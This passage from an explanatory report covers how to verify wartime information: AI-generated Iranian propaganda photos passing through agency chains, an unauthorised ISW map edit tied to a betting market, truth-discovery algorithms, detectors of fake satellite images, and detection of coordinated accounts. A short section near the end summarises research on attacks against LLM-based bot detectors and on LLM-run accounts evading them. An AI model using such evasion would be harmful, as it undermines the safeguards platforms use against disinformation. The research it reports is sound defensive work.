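News organisations run a similar risk when they buy pictures through a chain of suppliers. The false images of Iran that Der Spiegel removed in March 2026 came from SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency. According to DW, SalamPix supplied the images to Abaca Press in France, which passed them to the German picture services dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago, and these services supplied the newsrooms. According to The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media*, Der Spiegel found that at least nine other German outlets had used SalamPix material, including Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung and DW itself.

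A program that counted publishers could have found ten apparent sources for material from one small agency, though the outlets did not necessarily publish the same pictures. The error would have been larger if the program had given these well-known outlets more weight than SalamPix.

Each company in the chain relied on checks by the one before it. In *A question of trust*, a commentary for Kaptur, the photo-industry executive Paul Melcher explains that agencies usually vet a supplier once and then accept what it sends. The Dutch news agency ANP handles about 60,000 images a day from 129 partners, so spending one minute checking each image would take 1,000 hours of work a day. DW received an average of 140,000 agency images a day in early 2026.

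Under a principle known as agency privilege, German law also generally allows publishers to trust material from recognised agencies without verifying it themselves. They lose this protection if they have concrete reasons for doubt, and they must act quickly when an agency withdraws an image.

Melcher argues that spreading responsibility along the chain gives every company a reason to check, and he opposes attempts by some magazines to make agencies accept full liability. His argument depends on the companies checking. If four companies each independently caught 90% of fakes, one fake in 10,000 would get through, but if the last three relied on the first company's check, one in ten would. The SalamPix images appear to have moved through a chain of companies that relied on earlier checks, until another agency in the network became suspicious.

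That warning came from the Belgian news agency Belga. ANP then examined the files, found several signs of manipulation and blocked about 1,000 SalamPix images, although it suspected only some of them. It told the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, which had unknowingly used three. Der Spiegel asked the forensics company Neuramancer to examine five pictures. The company classified three as likely AI-generated, found traces of the image generator Flux 2 in a fourth and cleared the fifth, a picture of schoolgirls. Because Der Spiegel chose pictures that already looked suspicious, these results do not show what share of the collection was false.

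The problem may also predate the war. DW found deformed hands and misaligned windows in a SalamPix picture of a protest dated November 2022. If that picture was false too, an agency that vetted SalamPix only once would have kept trusting it for more than three years. The news agency AFP has also passed on an official Iranian fake. In 2008 the Revolutionary Guards added a fourth missile to a photograph to hide a failed launch, and the picture reached front pages through AFP.

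In the SalamPix case, editors and agency staff decided what to publish, and none of these accounts describes an algorithm changing an alert or forecast because of the pictures. Agencies sent their customers "kill notices" telling them to stop using the images. Software that had copied a picture from a news website would not normally receive such a notice, so it could keep the false evidence after the publisher had removed it.

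### The Myrnohrad bet and dependence on one map

Polymarket's bet on Myrnohrad relied on a single source of record, the map published by the Institute for the Study of War, so anyone who could change the map did not need a second false report. The sequence of events is partly disputed.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 November, just before 10:48 UTC | The map shows Russian control of the town and the bet resolves, according to 404 Media |
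| Night of 15–16 November, Washington time | Someone makes the unauthorised edit, according to ISW |
| 16 November, before the working day | ISW's map no longer contains the edit |
| 17 November | ISW acknowledges the edit and apologises |
| 18 November | ISW removes a researcher's name from its website |

The disagreement over the date affects the case for manipulation. If the bet resolved at 10:48 UTC on 15 November, an edit made that night in Washington would have come too late to influence it. Responsible Statecraft says that the bettors won when night fell on 15 November, which fits ISW's date better. Responsible Statecraft also describes the edit as a change at a key intersection, with no sign that Russian troops had advanced there.

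ISW said in its statement that the edit had not affected its assessments or later maps, but it did not name the person, explain the motive or mention betting. In a separate comment, it strongly objected to the use of its maps to settle bets and said it had not consented to this.

The financial motive remains an inference. Neither the reported firing of a researcher nor the removal of a name shows that anyone at ISW placed a bet or accepted a payment. An employee could have made an unauthorised edit for another reason.

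Polymarket users also suspected an earlier case. On 29 October, shortly before another bet resolved, ISW's map showed that Russia had taken a railway in the city of Kupiansk. Two rival maps, DeepState and Liveuamap, did not show this advance, according to Responsible Statecraft. The evidence for this case is much weaker, because mapmakers often disagree about a front line and ISW has not called the Kupiansk change unauthorised. People who search through many bets after losing money will also find some suspicious coincidences by chance.

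The Myrnohrad bet paid out according to what the map showed, so even excellent evidence that Ukraine still held the town might not have changed the result. Anyone proposing an outcome to Polymarket's software had reason to check the map rather than who held the town. Requiring a second map to agree would have helped only if its makers had neither copied ISW nor accepted the same false report.

ISW has since added one note that tells readers when edits are under way and another that marks the map as final for the day. These notes would have warned a careful reader not to rely on a change made in the middle of the night, but they would not protect software that read only the coloured areas, or bettors whose rules did not account for the notes.

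### Estimating reliability when sources copy each other

The accuracy of sources is rarely known in advance, so researchers have tried to estimate it from the claims themselves. This is circular, because sources are rated by whether their claims are true, while claims are judged by the accuracy of their sources. Copying between sources makes the problem harder, because a repeated mistake can look like independent agreement.

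*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) illustrates the problem with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3, and source 5 adds an error of its own.

| Scientist | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
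| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A simple vote gets three of the five wrong. Source 1 is always right and source 3 is right only 40% of the time, but if the system scores each source against the result of the vote, it gets these two figures the wrong way round. Giving more weight to the sources that seem accurate would therefore reinforce the mistake.

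**AccuCopy**, Dong and colleagues' algorithm, looks for copied errors. Two good sources should often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Suppose two sources are each right 90% of the time, every question has five possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. The table shows how likely they are to match on one question.

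| Match | If independent | If one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | 0.81 | 0.882 | 1.1 |
| Same false answer | 0.002 | 0.0804 | 40 |

Shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying, but correct answers that sources have in common are almost no evidence of it. In the example, sources 1 and 2 agree on three answers, all true, and the researchers put the probability that they are independent at 92%. Sources 3 and 4 share three false answers, which makes copying much more likely.

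The algorithm works in rounds:

1. It gives every source the same accuracy and every answer the same probability.
2. It compares each pair of sources and estimates the probability that one copies the other.
3. It adds up the support for each answer. More accurate sources count for more, and the algorithm reduces each vote by the chance that the source copied it.
4. It recalculates each source's accuracy as the average probability of its answers.
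5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the accuracies stop changing, or until it finds that the answers are switching back and forth.

If the algorithm treated sources 4 and 5 as certain copiers and assumed an 80% copying rate, source 3 would keep one full vote. Source 4 would get 0.2 of a vote, and source 5 would get 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 because it could have copied from either source 3 or source 4. The three sources would have 1.24 votes in total instead of 3, too few to outvote sources 1 and 2 on Dewitt and Halevy. BEA would still lead narrowly on Carey, but source 1 would be rated more accurate than source 3, and its extra weight in the next round could change the result to UC Irvine.

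Dong and colleagues tested AccuCopy on lists of authors from 877 online bookshops and checked the results for 100 randomly chosen books against the covers. A simple vote was right for 71% of the books, a version that estimated accuracy but ignored copying was right for 79%, and AccuCopy was right for 87%. When only the ten most-copied shops voted, the result was right for just 58%.

Most of the voting errors in this test were missing authors rather than lies, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the algorithm would perform against an adversary. A planted story could defeat the algorithm if it had enough support to win the early rounds. The algorithm would then treat the shared story as true and apply a ratio of about 1.1 instead of 40, so it would find little evidence of copying. It would also raise the estimated accuracy of the sources that had lied. AccuCopy checks for copying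 from the first round to stop a heavily copied source from dominating in this way, but the check cannot make up for a lack of honest reports, and soon after a supposed explosion the planted reports may be the only ones.

Event detection is also harder than listing authors. The question of whether an explosion happened has only one wrong answer, so two independent sources will make the same mistake more often. With the figures above, the likelihood ratio for a shared mistake falls from 40 to about 8. If a decoy tank deceived three independent analysts, the algorithm might wrongly flag them as having copied one another. The algorithm also needs a long shared record to compare, which new accounts reporting a single event do not have.

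Comparing every pair of sources also takes much more computation as the number of sources grows. AccuCopy took about three minutes on the bookshops, which formed about 385,000 pairs. The 63,325 web domains that El Ouadi and Beskow counted in GDELT would form about two billion pairs, although a practical system could skip pairs that never cover the same event.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method may also miss copying from a good source, because such copying leaves few shared mistakes. An attacker who later took over that source could reach all its copiers at once. The survey also notes that several sources may copy from the same one, or copy through intermediaries. The German newsrooms did both when they received SalamPix pictures from different agencies. Someone looking for direct copying between the newsrooms would have misunderstood how the pictures reached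 them.

Some methods in the survey work out who copied whom from the order in which sources change their information. This suits news better than comparing sources at a single moment. For example, the times of posts and broadcasts showed how the false tariff headline of April 2025 spread from X to Reuters, but not where it began.

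## Detecting false satellite images

A fusion program can discount copies of a story, but someone still has to judge the image that started it. That person must determine separately whether software generated the file, which pixels, if any, someone changed, and whether the claimed event happened.

An altered image can still show a real event. On 28 February 2026, the first day of US strikes on Iran, an account on X posted a colour image of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. SpaceNews attributed the post to MizarVision, although that company disowns all X accounts in its name. The image closely resembled one that Vantor had released earlier that day from WorldView-1, which photographs only in black and white. SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* reports that Vantor's Stephen Wood said someone had added the colour with AI. He did not dispute the fire. A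 detector that flagged the file as altered would have been right, but an analyst who then dismissed the fire would probably have been wrong. A decoy creates the opposite problem, because an unaltered image of it can appear to show an event that isn't real.

Checking a picture may also take more than one method. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* found Google's hidden watermark in the picture, which showed that someone had used AI, but not whether AI had created the whole scene or edited a real one. The layout of the base did not match maps, which suggested that AI had created the whole scene.

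### Traces in the file

Detection software looks for five main kinds of trace.

Small differences between the light-sensitive elements in a camera leave a faint pattern, called **sensor noise**, in every picture. A patch pasted in from another camera's picture has a different pattern, and a generated patch has no camera pattern. But satellite companies sharpen images and stretch them to fit a map, which can disturb the pattern in genuine files.

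**Frequency patterns** appear because many generators create a small picture internally and then enlarge it in steps, which can leave a faint, regular grid. A Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each repeating pattern occurs in an image, shows the grid as unusual peaks.

**Texture** includes how neighbouring pixel values occur together, which GANs often reproduce badly. It also includes larger repetitions, such as the cloned smoke plumes in the false image of Ras Laffan.

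**Relations between spectral bands** offer a check specific to satellite images, since many satellites record near-infrared light as well as red, green and blue. Healthy plants reflect near-infrared much more strongly than concrete does. If someone painted a forest over a concrete site but changed only the visible colours, the infrared band would still show concrete. This check needs the supplier's full file, including the infrared band. *Deepfake Geography* points out that two of the main research datasets contain only red, green and blue.

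**Features from pretrained vision models** are lists of numbers that a large neural network produces to represent an image. Examples of such networks include CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. Researchers usually leave the network unchanged and train a small classifier on these numbers to separate real images from fake ones.

Compression, resizing and screenshots can destroy many of these traces. Suppose a generator makes alternate pixels one unit too bright and one unit too dark. If software shrinks the picture to half its size by averaging neighbouring pixels, the errors cancel out, removing the trace. Geoawesome, a website about mapping technology, warns that cropping, recompression or screenshots remove common traces. The table shows the expected effects on each kind of trace, inferred from how the processes work rather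 than from measurements.

| Trace | Likely effect of compression, resizing or a screenshot |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Usually lost, because compression discards faint detail |
| Frequency patterns | Compression weakens them, and resizing can move or erase them |
| Texture | Fine texture disappears, but large repeated patches remain |
| Relations between bands | Compression may preserve them, but a screenshot keeps only the visible colours |
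| Pretrained features | Most likely to survive, because they also reflect larger shapes |

Zhao, whose team made the fake images of Tacoma, expects detection methods based on visual flaws, statistics or frequencies to become less reliable as image generators improve.

### The Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset

A detector can score well by learning the habits of one generator or one collection of real images. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States built the Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset, which *GDD* describes, to test for this. It contains 18,410 images:

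- **8,500 real images** from six existing collections, taken by satellites and aircraft.
- **7,500 fully generated images** from eight generators, one GAN and seven diffusion models. For the generators that accept text, another AI model wrote descriptions of real satellite images to use as prompts.
- **2,410 manipulated images**, in which the researchers copied an area within a picture, pasted in content from another picture, or used a diffusion model to redraw part of the scene. A mask records the altered pixels in each one.

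The researchers trained detectors on real images from three of the collections and fakes from five of the generators, then tested them in three ways. The in-domain test used new images from the same collections and generators. The cross-generator test used the same collections but three new generators. The cross-domain test used those three new generators and took its real images from the other three collections.

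The table compares five detectors by the share of images each classified correctly. UnivFD uses CLIP features, while AIDE and Co-Spy combine CLIP features with finer traces. The DINOv3 detector adds one trainable layer to DINOv3. SimLBR also uses DINOv3, but its training mixes small amounts of fake features into real ones so that it learns a narrow definition of "real".

| Detector | In-domain | Cross-generator | Cross-domain | Real / fake correct, cross-domain |
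|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| DINOv3 detector | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.72 |
| Co-Spy | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.83 |
| SimLBR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| UnivFD | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.72 |

AIDE's score fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when the fakes came from new generators, and to 0.81 when the real images also came from new sources. It caught 79% of the fakes in both of these harder tests, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.81 came entirely from mistaking real images for fakes. AIDE correctly identified 98% of real images from familiar collections but only 82% from new ones. False alarms could therefore rise suddenly when an operator starts buying images from a new supplier, even without an attack.

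Real images were especially hard to classify when they had clouds, low contrast or few features. Co-Spy labelled 272 of 333 real images from one collection as fake. Increasing the contrast of that collection reduced AIDE's errors from 100 to 81, but the DINOv3 detector's errors rose from 40 to 44. Greyscale images also caused mistakes, which matters because satellites such as WorldView-1 produce only greyscale images.

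Detection rates varied even more with the generator. The DINOv3 detector caught 324 of 333 fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only 101 of 333 from RSPaint, a model that edits real satellite images. Co-Spy did best on RSPaint, catching 192. Many wartime fakes, including the Tehran Times picture, start from a real image, so the RSPaint results may better indicate how well detectors would catch them than the overall accuracy does.

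The test did not include screenshots or recompressed copies of the same images. AIDE and UnivFD were trained on randomly compressed and blurred images, which may help them classify such copies, but the test did not measure how much. People usually see these fakes on social media platforms, which compress and resize images, so accuracy in practice could be lower.

### Why earlier scores looked better

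Earlier studies reported higher accuracy because their test images came from the same collections as their training images. *Deepfake Geography* compared two types of neural network on images from DM-AER, a large set of StyleGAN2 fakes, and FSI, the set made by Zhao and colleagues. A vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of a picture directly, classified 95.11% of the images correctly. A convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small areas of the picture, classified 87.02% correctly. The study also cites a method that reached 99.5% on the same two datasets.

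Both detectors had trained on other fakes from these datasets, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would detect fakes from an unfamiliar generator. The Oak Ridge tests show that a detector can do much worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of real and fake images that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. After training on FSI, AIDE scored 1.00 on FSI, 0.61 on DM-AER, 0.48 on GDD and 0.41 on RSFAKE-1M, a dataset of diffusion-model fakes.

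Some older datasets also contain obvious clues that an image is fake. *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) describes blurring, warped features and website logos. A detector trained on these datasets could learn to recognise such flaws and then miss a cleaner fake.

The variety of training images seems to matter more than their number. Detectors trained on the million images in RSFAKE-1M averaged 0.63 on the other three datasets, while those trained on GDD, which is about 2% of the size, averaged 0.71. However, this comparison comes from GDD's creators. Variety also seems to matter for the pretrained models. In the cross-domain test, a version of DINOv3 trained on ordinary web pictures scored 0.82, while one trained only on satellite images scored 0.77.

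### Finding the altered pixels

If someone has edited only part of an image, an analyst needs to know which part. Manipulation localisation does this by marking the altered pixels. The usual score is F1, which combines two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of marked pixels that someone really altered.
- **Recall** is the share of altered pixels that the software marked.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

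Suppose a forger alters 1,000 pixels and the software marks 2,000, including 800 of the altered ones. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.53, where 1 is a perfect score on each measure.

The Oak Ridge team tested TruFor, which combines noise patterns with an analysis of what the picture shows. The table compares the version its developers released with versions trained on GDD and on FLDCF, an older satellite dataset.

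| Version of TruFor | F1 on FLDCF | F1 on GDD |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.486 | 0.620 |
| Trained on FLDCF | 0.951 | 0.266 |
| Trained on GDD | 0.411 | 0.795 |

Training on FLDCF produced a nearly perfect score on that dataset but only 0.266 on GDD. A program that marked every pixel as fake would score about the same (0.26) on an image with 15% of its pixels altered. The released version, which had no satellite training, did much better on GDD, so training on a narrow set of satellite fakes was worse than no satellite training.

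Training on FLDCF may have led TruFor to detect the wrong kind of edit. Software made the dataset's fakes by restoring what had been in randomly removed areas, whereas a forger would normally add or remove something specific. But the version trained on GDD also did badly on FLDCF, so it had not learned a general method either.

Detection scores also depended on the type of edit. After training on GDD, TruFor scored 0.890 on generated patches pasted into real images, but only 0.641 on objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture. A copied object has the same camera noise as its surroundings, so the software has fewer differences to find. The fake forest on Yandex Maps was also made by copying within the image, although people could see the repetition.

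Even the 0.795 score may be optimistic for real use, because a single model, RSPaint, produced all the generated edits, and the dataset has no separate localisation test with unfamiliar generators or image sources. Arndt and colleagues, from the same laboratory, built a smaller set of 30 real and 30 carefully altered images, with records of when and how the satellite captured them. They recommend using it to evaluate detectors rather than train them.

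### What a flag means when fakes are rare

A detector's accuracy does not tell an analyst how likely a flagged image is to be false. That also depends on the base rate, the share of incoming images that are false. In the cross-domain test, the DINOv3 detector correctly classified 93% of real images and 72% of fakes. It therefore flagged 7% of real images by mistake. If p is the base rate, the share of flagged images that are false is:

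0.72p / (0.72p + 0.07(1 − p))

The table applies this to 100,000 incoming images.

| | One false image in 1,000 | One false image in ten |
|---|---|---|
| False images | 100 | 10,000 |
| False images flagged | 72 | 7,200 |
| Real images flagged | 6,993 | 6,300 |
| False images missed | 28 | 2,800 |
| Share of flagged images that are false | 1% | 53% |

The lower rate might apply to a feed from established suppliers and the higher one to dramatic war pictures on social media, but nobody knows the actual rate for either. At the lower rate, a system that automatically rejected flagged images would lose about 97 genuine images for every fake it stopped. If analysts instead spent five minutes checking each flagged image, they would need almost 590 hours. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.07% of genuine images, a hundredth of the share it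 wrongly flags now.

The second case is better, but the detector still misses 2,800 fakes. It would do worse if all the fakes came from RSPaint, because it caught only 30% of RSPaint's images. Only about a third of the images it flagged would then be fake.

A detection tool's confidence score is not conclusive evidence that an image is fake. ImageWhisperer gave a supposed satellite image of burning oil fields in Qatar a 73% chance of being AI-generated, but DW, which reported the score, warned that such tools produce false positives. The image also had a visible watermark from Google's Gemini, which was much better evidence that it was AI-generated.

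False positives could also help someone discredit a genuine image. If the five detectors made independent mistakes, the chance that at least one would flag a real picture in the cross-domain test would be:

1 − 0.82 × 0.93 × 0.54 × 0.79 × 0.68 = 0.78

The real figure is probably lower, because some images are difficult for more than one detector. But it is at least 46%, the share that Co-Spy flagged on its own. A government that wanted to dismiss evidence of an attack could try several detectors and publish only the result it liked.

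### Checks outside the file

Analysts can also check an image against facts that hold whether or not its pixels are flawed. Many of these checks still work on a screenshot.

**Shadows** give clues about when a satellite took a picture. On flat ground, the length of a shadow is:

height of the object / tan(height of the sun above the horizon, in degrees)

In Bahrain at noon, the sun stands about 87° above the horizon in late June and about 40° in late December. A building 10 metres high would cast a shadow of about half a metre in June and almost 12 metres in December. Satellites usually pass at other times of day, so an analyst has to calculate the expected shadow length from the image's claimed time as well as its date. The shadow's direction should also match the sun's position.

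Shadows that don't fit the sun's position on the claimed date can expose a false date. Matching shadows are only weak evidence that the date is right, because the sun follows almost the same path on the same date every year, and a picture from last March would have the right shadows for this March. An edited image keeps the real shadows of everything the forger left alone, so the most useful clue may be an added object whose shadow has a different direction or length from those around it.

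**Satellite positions** can show that an image did not come from the claimed satellite at the claimed time. Anyone can calculate where a satellite was at a given time using public tracking data, which describes its orbit in a format called a two-line element set. Luke Fischer, a co-founder of the imagery marketplace SkyFi, told SpaceNews that customers could use this data to check images attributed to a specific satellite and time. A typical imaging satellite circles the Earth about 15 times a day, and its successive paths are about 2,700 kilometres apart at the equator, so it cannot photograph most places on any one pass. But the check requires the satellite's name and a time, and a match shows only that the satellite could have taken the picture.

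**Older images** can reveal the original that a forger used, as the parked cars did in the Tehran Times case. Google Earth is especially useful because it keeps a dated archive. Tech Policy Press' *Google Earth AI fiasco underscores why tech firms must listen* describes how journalists, human rights investigators and courts rely on it. But one archive is not always enough. When Strick checked the forest copied over the military area in Seoul, Google Earth had blurred the site, but an archive from the mapping company Esri showed its buildings and roads.

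An image from another provider can show whether the claimed damage exists. It should come from a different satellite, because two companies may resell the same picture, and it should be taken soon after the claimed event. An earlier image cannot rule the event out, and workers may have cleared the debris before a much later one is taken.

Radar and heat sensors can help check what an ordinary satellite image shows. Radar can show a collapsed building or a missing ship, but not scorched paint. The company Ursa Space Systems compares radar with ordinary images, ship signals and public reports. Heat sensors can confirm a fire. Human Rights Watch's *Niger military drone strike kills 17 civilians* (2026) used NASA data that detected active fires in the village of Kokoloko at 1:31 p.m. on 6 January, and later satellite images that showed burn marks absent on the morning of the strike. The data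 and images confirmed that there had been a fire, and witnesses linked it to the strike.

Most of these checks need a person to choose the right comparison image and interpret it. Software can calculate an orbit or a shadow quickly, but it may not account for the crater a supposed attack would have left or for a hangar roof that has always been dark.

### The false fire at Niamey airport

False images can accompany real events, as they did after the attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital. Residents heard gunfire and explosions shortly after midnight on 29 January 2026, according to Channels TV's *What we know about Niger airport attack* (2026). False pictures of the civilian terminal on fire then spread online.

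Vantor's GeoEye-1 satellite photographed the airport the same day. Wood told SpaceNews that his team had compared features on the ground and could easily see that someone had altered the whole online picture, which showed a different airport.

The wrong layout was enough to show that the picture was not of Niamey, and comparing it with any clear older image of the airport could have revealed the mismatch. But the terminal might still have burned, so checking that claim required an image taken after the attack. The company's same-day image could be used to check both the layout and the state of the terminal.

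This is Vantor's own account, and the company benefits when customers trust its images. However, it also released pictures from that day to the news media, so other people could examine the site. One of them, in Getty Images' *Niamey Airport And Military Bases After Attack* (2026), shows the runway and surrounding bases.

The attack did cause damage elsewhere at the airport. Crisis Group's *Islamic State Assault on Niger Airport Tests Military Rulers* cites satellite images of damage to at least three hangars at the military base. AFP saw burnt areas near the runway, and two aircraft from the airline Asky were hit. A program that rejected every report accompanied by the false picture would have missed a real attack.

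According to SpaceNews, news reports used the altered image, so journalists or editors apparently accepted it. None of the accounts mentions an automated system issuing an alert because of it.

### When companies withhold images

Wood's argument that fakes are easy to expose depends on commercial satellite imagery being widely available, and much of it was unavailable during the Iran war. On 9 March 2026, Planet Labs extended its delay on releasing images to two weeks and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases to the restricted area, which already included the Gulf states and Iraq.

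Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to attack allied personnel and civilians. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that Planet had consulted experts inside and outside government but described the delay as its own decision. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) reported that Planet also cited a longer period of risk from recent images.

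The restrictions became much stricter in early April, when Planet agreed to withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely. It said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so. The policy covered images from 9 March onwards, and Planet expected it to last until the war ended. The company would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*.

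Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Its own controls could limit who ordered new images or bought old ones of areas where US and allied forces were operating. Vantor gave reasons similar to Planet's for these controls and said that no government had required them. It continued to supply journalists with images of Iran without delay, but it has never given news organisations pictures of US or allied forces.

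Google Earth's archive was still available despite these policies, so people could identify the 2025 image behind the Tehran Times picture, but the policies could prevent them from finding out whether a particular radar had been damaged in the previous week. Vantor's limits on old images could also make "before" pictures harder to get. Its policy on allied forces ruled it out as a source for journalists checking claims about US bases, which were the subject of several prominent fakes.

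The delays mattered most for fast systems. Under Planet's two-week rule, a false image posted on 10 March could not be compared with Planet's own image from that day until 24 March, unless Planet released it early. An event database could have recorded the supposed attack within an hour, and forecasters could have used that record for two weeks. This is an inference from the delays, and no public evidence shows that it happened.

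DW and The Decoder both linked the lack of recent images to the spread of fakes. The explanation is plausible, but neither outlet measured how many fakes would have spread anyway. Cheap AI tools and intense interest in the war could have produced a similar surge. Other suppliers also still provided some recent images. The New York Times, for example, published images of the damaged US base in Bahrain from the European company Airbus.

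Critics questioned whether withholding images would protect anyone. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, thought it would affect the American public's understanding more than the battlefield. In *'It probably will start a precedent'*, she said it appeared to be the first time a company had restricted images of such a large region. She also cited the strike on a school in Iran, where Planet's images had helped establish the extent of the damage before the indefinite restriction began.

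The safety concern is still reasonable, because a recent image that could help a journalist check a claim could also help an army choose its next target. Delaying the image's release reduces that risk but also makes the image less useful for checking an alert. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery, almost four months after the start of the period for which it had withheld images.

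## Detecting coordinated accounts and machine-written posts

Analysts can check a suspicious satellite image against another image of the same place, but they often have nothing to compare with a post about an explosion. Detection software therefore examines who is posting rather than whether the explosion happened. It can score each account separately, search for groups of accounts that act alike, or judge whether a machine wrote the text.

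### Scoring single accounts

An account-scoring program turns an account's profile and history into numbers, such as its age, follower count and posting frequency. A classifier trained on accounts labelled as human or automated then scores the account. The best-known early example was Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. It scored Twitter accounts on request until Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023.

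These bot detectors assume that automated accounts behave in fixed, repetitive ways. Accounts run by language models can vary their wording and habits, and *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that the accuracy of leading detectors has fallen notably as a result. Published accuracy scores may also be too high. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), many benchmarks choose their human accounts at random. Most people post rarely, so a classifier can score well just by picking out accounts that post often. A fairer test would use people who post as often as bots do.

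Some newer detectors use a language model to judge whether an account is a bot. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein, 2026) found that two kinds of attack reduced the accuracy of such detectors by up to 48%. A defence that combined several language models remained 86% accurate under strong attacks.

Even a perfect detector of automation would not have flagged the staff of the Internet Research Agency, because they were people. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) recount in *TeleTwin* that many operations mix automated accounts with ones that people run, so researchers shifted their focus from single accounts to the links between them.

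### Finding groups that act alike

Group detection usually has four steps.

The first step is to choose a shared action, such as posting the same link, using the same hashtag or reposting the same message. Many methods also set a time limit. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020), for example, connected two accounts if they posted the same link within one minute of each other.

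**2. Measure similarity.** Sharing a rare link is more informative than sharing a popular one. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, therefore give each item this weight, where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item:

ln(1 + N/n)

Each account becomes a list of numbers, one for each item, found by multiplying the weight by the number of times the account used the item. The similarity of accounts a and b is the cosine between their lists:

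(a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the results. ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares in list a. The result is 0 if the accounts share nothing and 1 if their lists have the same proportions.

Suppose that there are 1,000 accounts, and that three of them each share two links once.

| Account | News story, shared by 500 accounts | Weather page, shared by 500 accounts | Obscure page, shared by 10 accounts |
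|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0 | 4.62 |
| B | 0 | 1.10 | 4.62 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

Accounts A and B share one link and have a similarity of 4.62² / (4.74 × 4.74) = 0.95. Accounts A and C also share one link, but their similarity is only 1.10² / (4.74 × 1.55) = 0.16. Without the weights, both pairs would score 0.5.

**3. Compare with chance.** Very active accounts share many items by accident. Silva and colleagues' software creates random versions of the two accounts that keep their activity and, on average, the popularity of each item. If β of B random versions are at least as similar as the real pair, then:

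p = (1 + β) / (1 + B)

A small p means that chance rarely produces such a close match. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. The p value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the busier pair, so the busier pair's similarity was no evidence of coordination. Two accounts that have each used hashtags 500 times typically reach a similarity above 0.9 by chance.

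**4. Extract the groups.** Software removes weak connections, then looks for clusters of accounts with many connections to each other. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) also removes accounts with few close matches, to avoid flagging ordinary users. Silva and colleagues instead rank accounts by multiplying each account's p-values across different actions and partners.

### Tests on known operations

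Researchers usually test these methods on accounts that a platform has attributed to an information operation and on ordinary accounts that discussed the same topics. Silva and colleagues used nine such datasets, and the best version of their method had a mean AUC of about 0.75. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen account from the operation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5.

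The AUC varied widely between operations. It was 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 for the Cuban one, but 0.34 for one of the Iranian operations, where the ordinary accounts were usually rated more suspicious than the operation's.

These scores also leave out most accounts. The method needs at least ten posts and ten different items from an account, and only about 10,000 of the 152,000 accounts met these conditions for any action. About half of the operations' accounts were too inactive to score.

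A cluster of similar accounts is weak evidence of an operation. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) analysed 26 labelled operations, building a separate network for each of seven kinds of shared action. Using their simplest model of chance, they judged the signal in 31 networks too weak for fast algorithms to detect. Their software still found a significantly dense group of accounts in 28 of these networks, but only four of those groups matched the operation significantly better than a random selection of accounts would have.

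Small groups are especially hard to find. In Iannucci and colleagues' idealised model, the better of two fast tests detects a small group of k accounts among n only if the signal exceeds:

√n / (k − 1)

The signal is the average of −ln(p) over all pairs in the group, minus 1, so it is zero for pairs that match only by chance. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 100 needs a signal of about 1, or a typical p of 0.13. A group of 20 needs a signal of 5.3, or a typical p of 0.002, so its members must act much more alike.

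In theory, combining four equally informative kinds of action halves the signal required for detection. The real gain was smaller, partly because pairs of accounts that shared any kind of action typically shared only 1.34 of the seven kinds.

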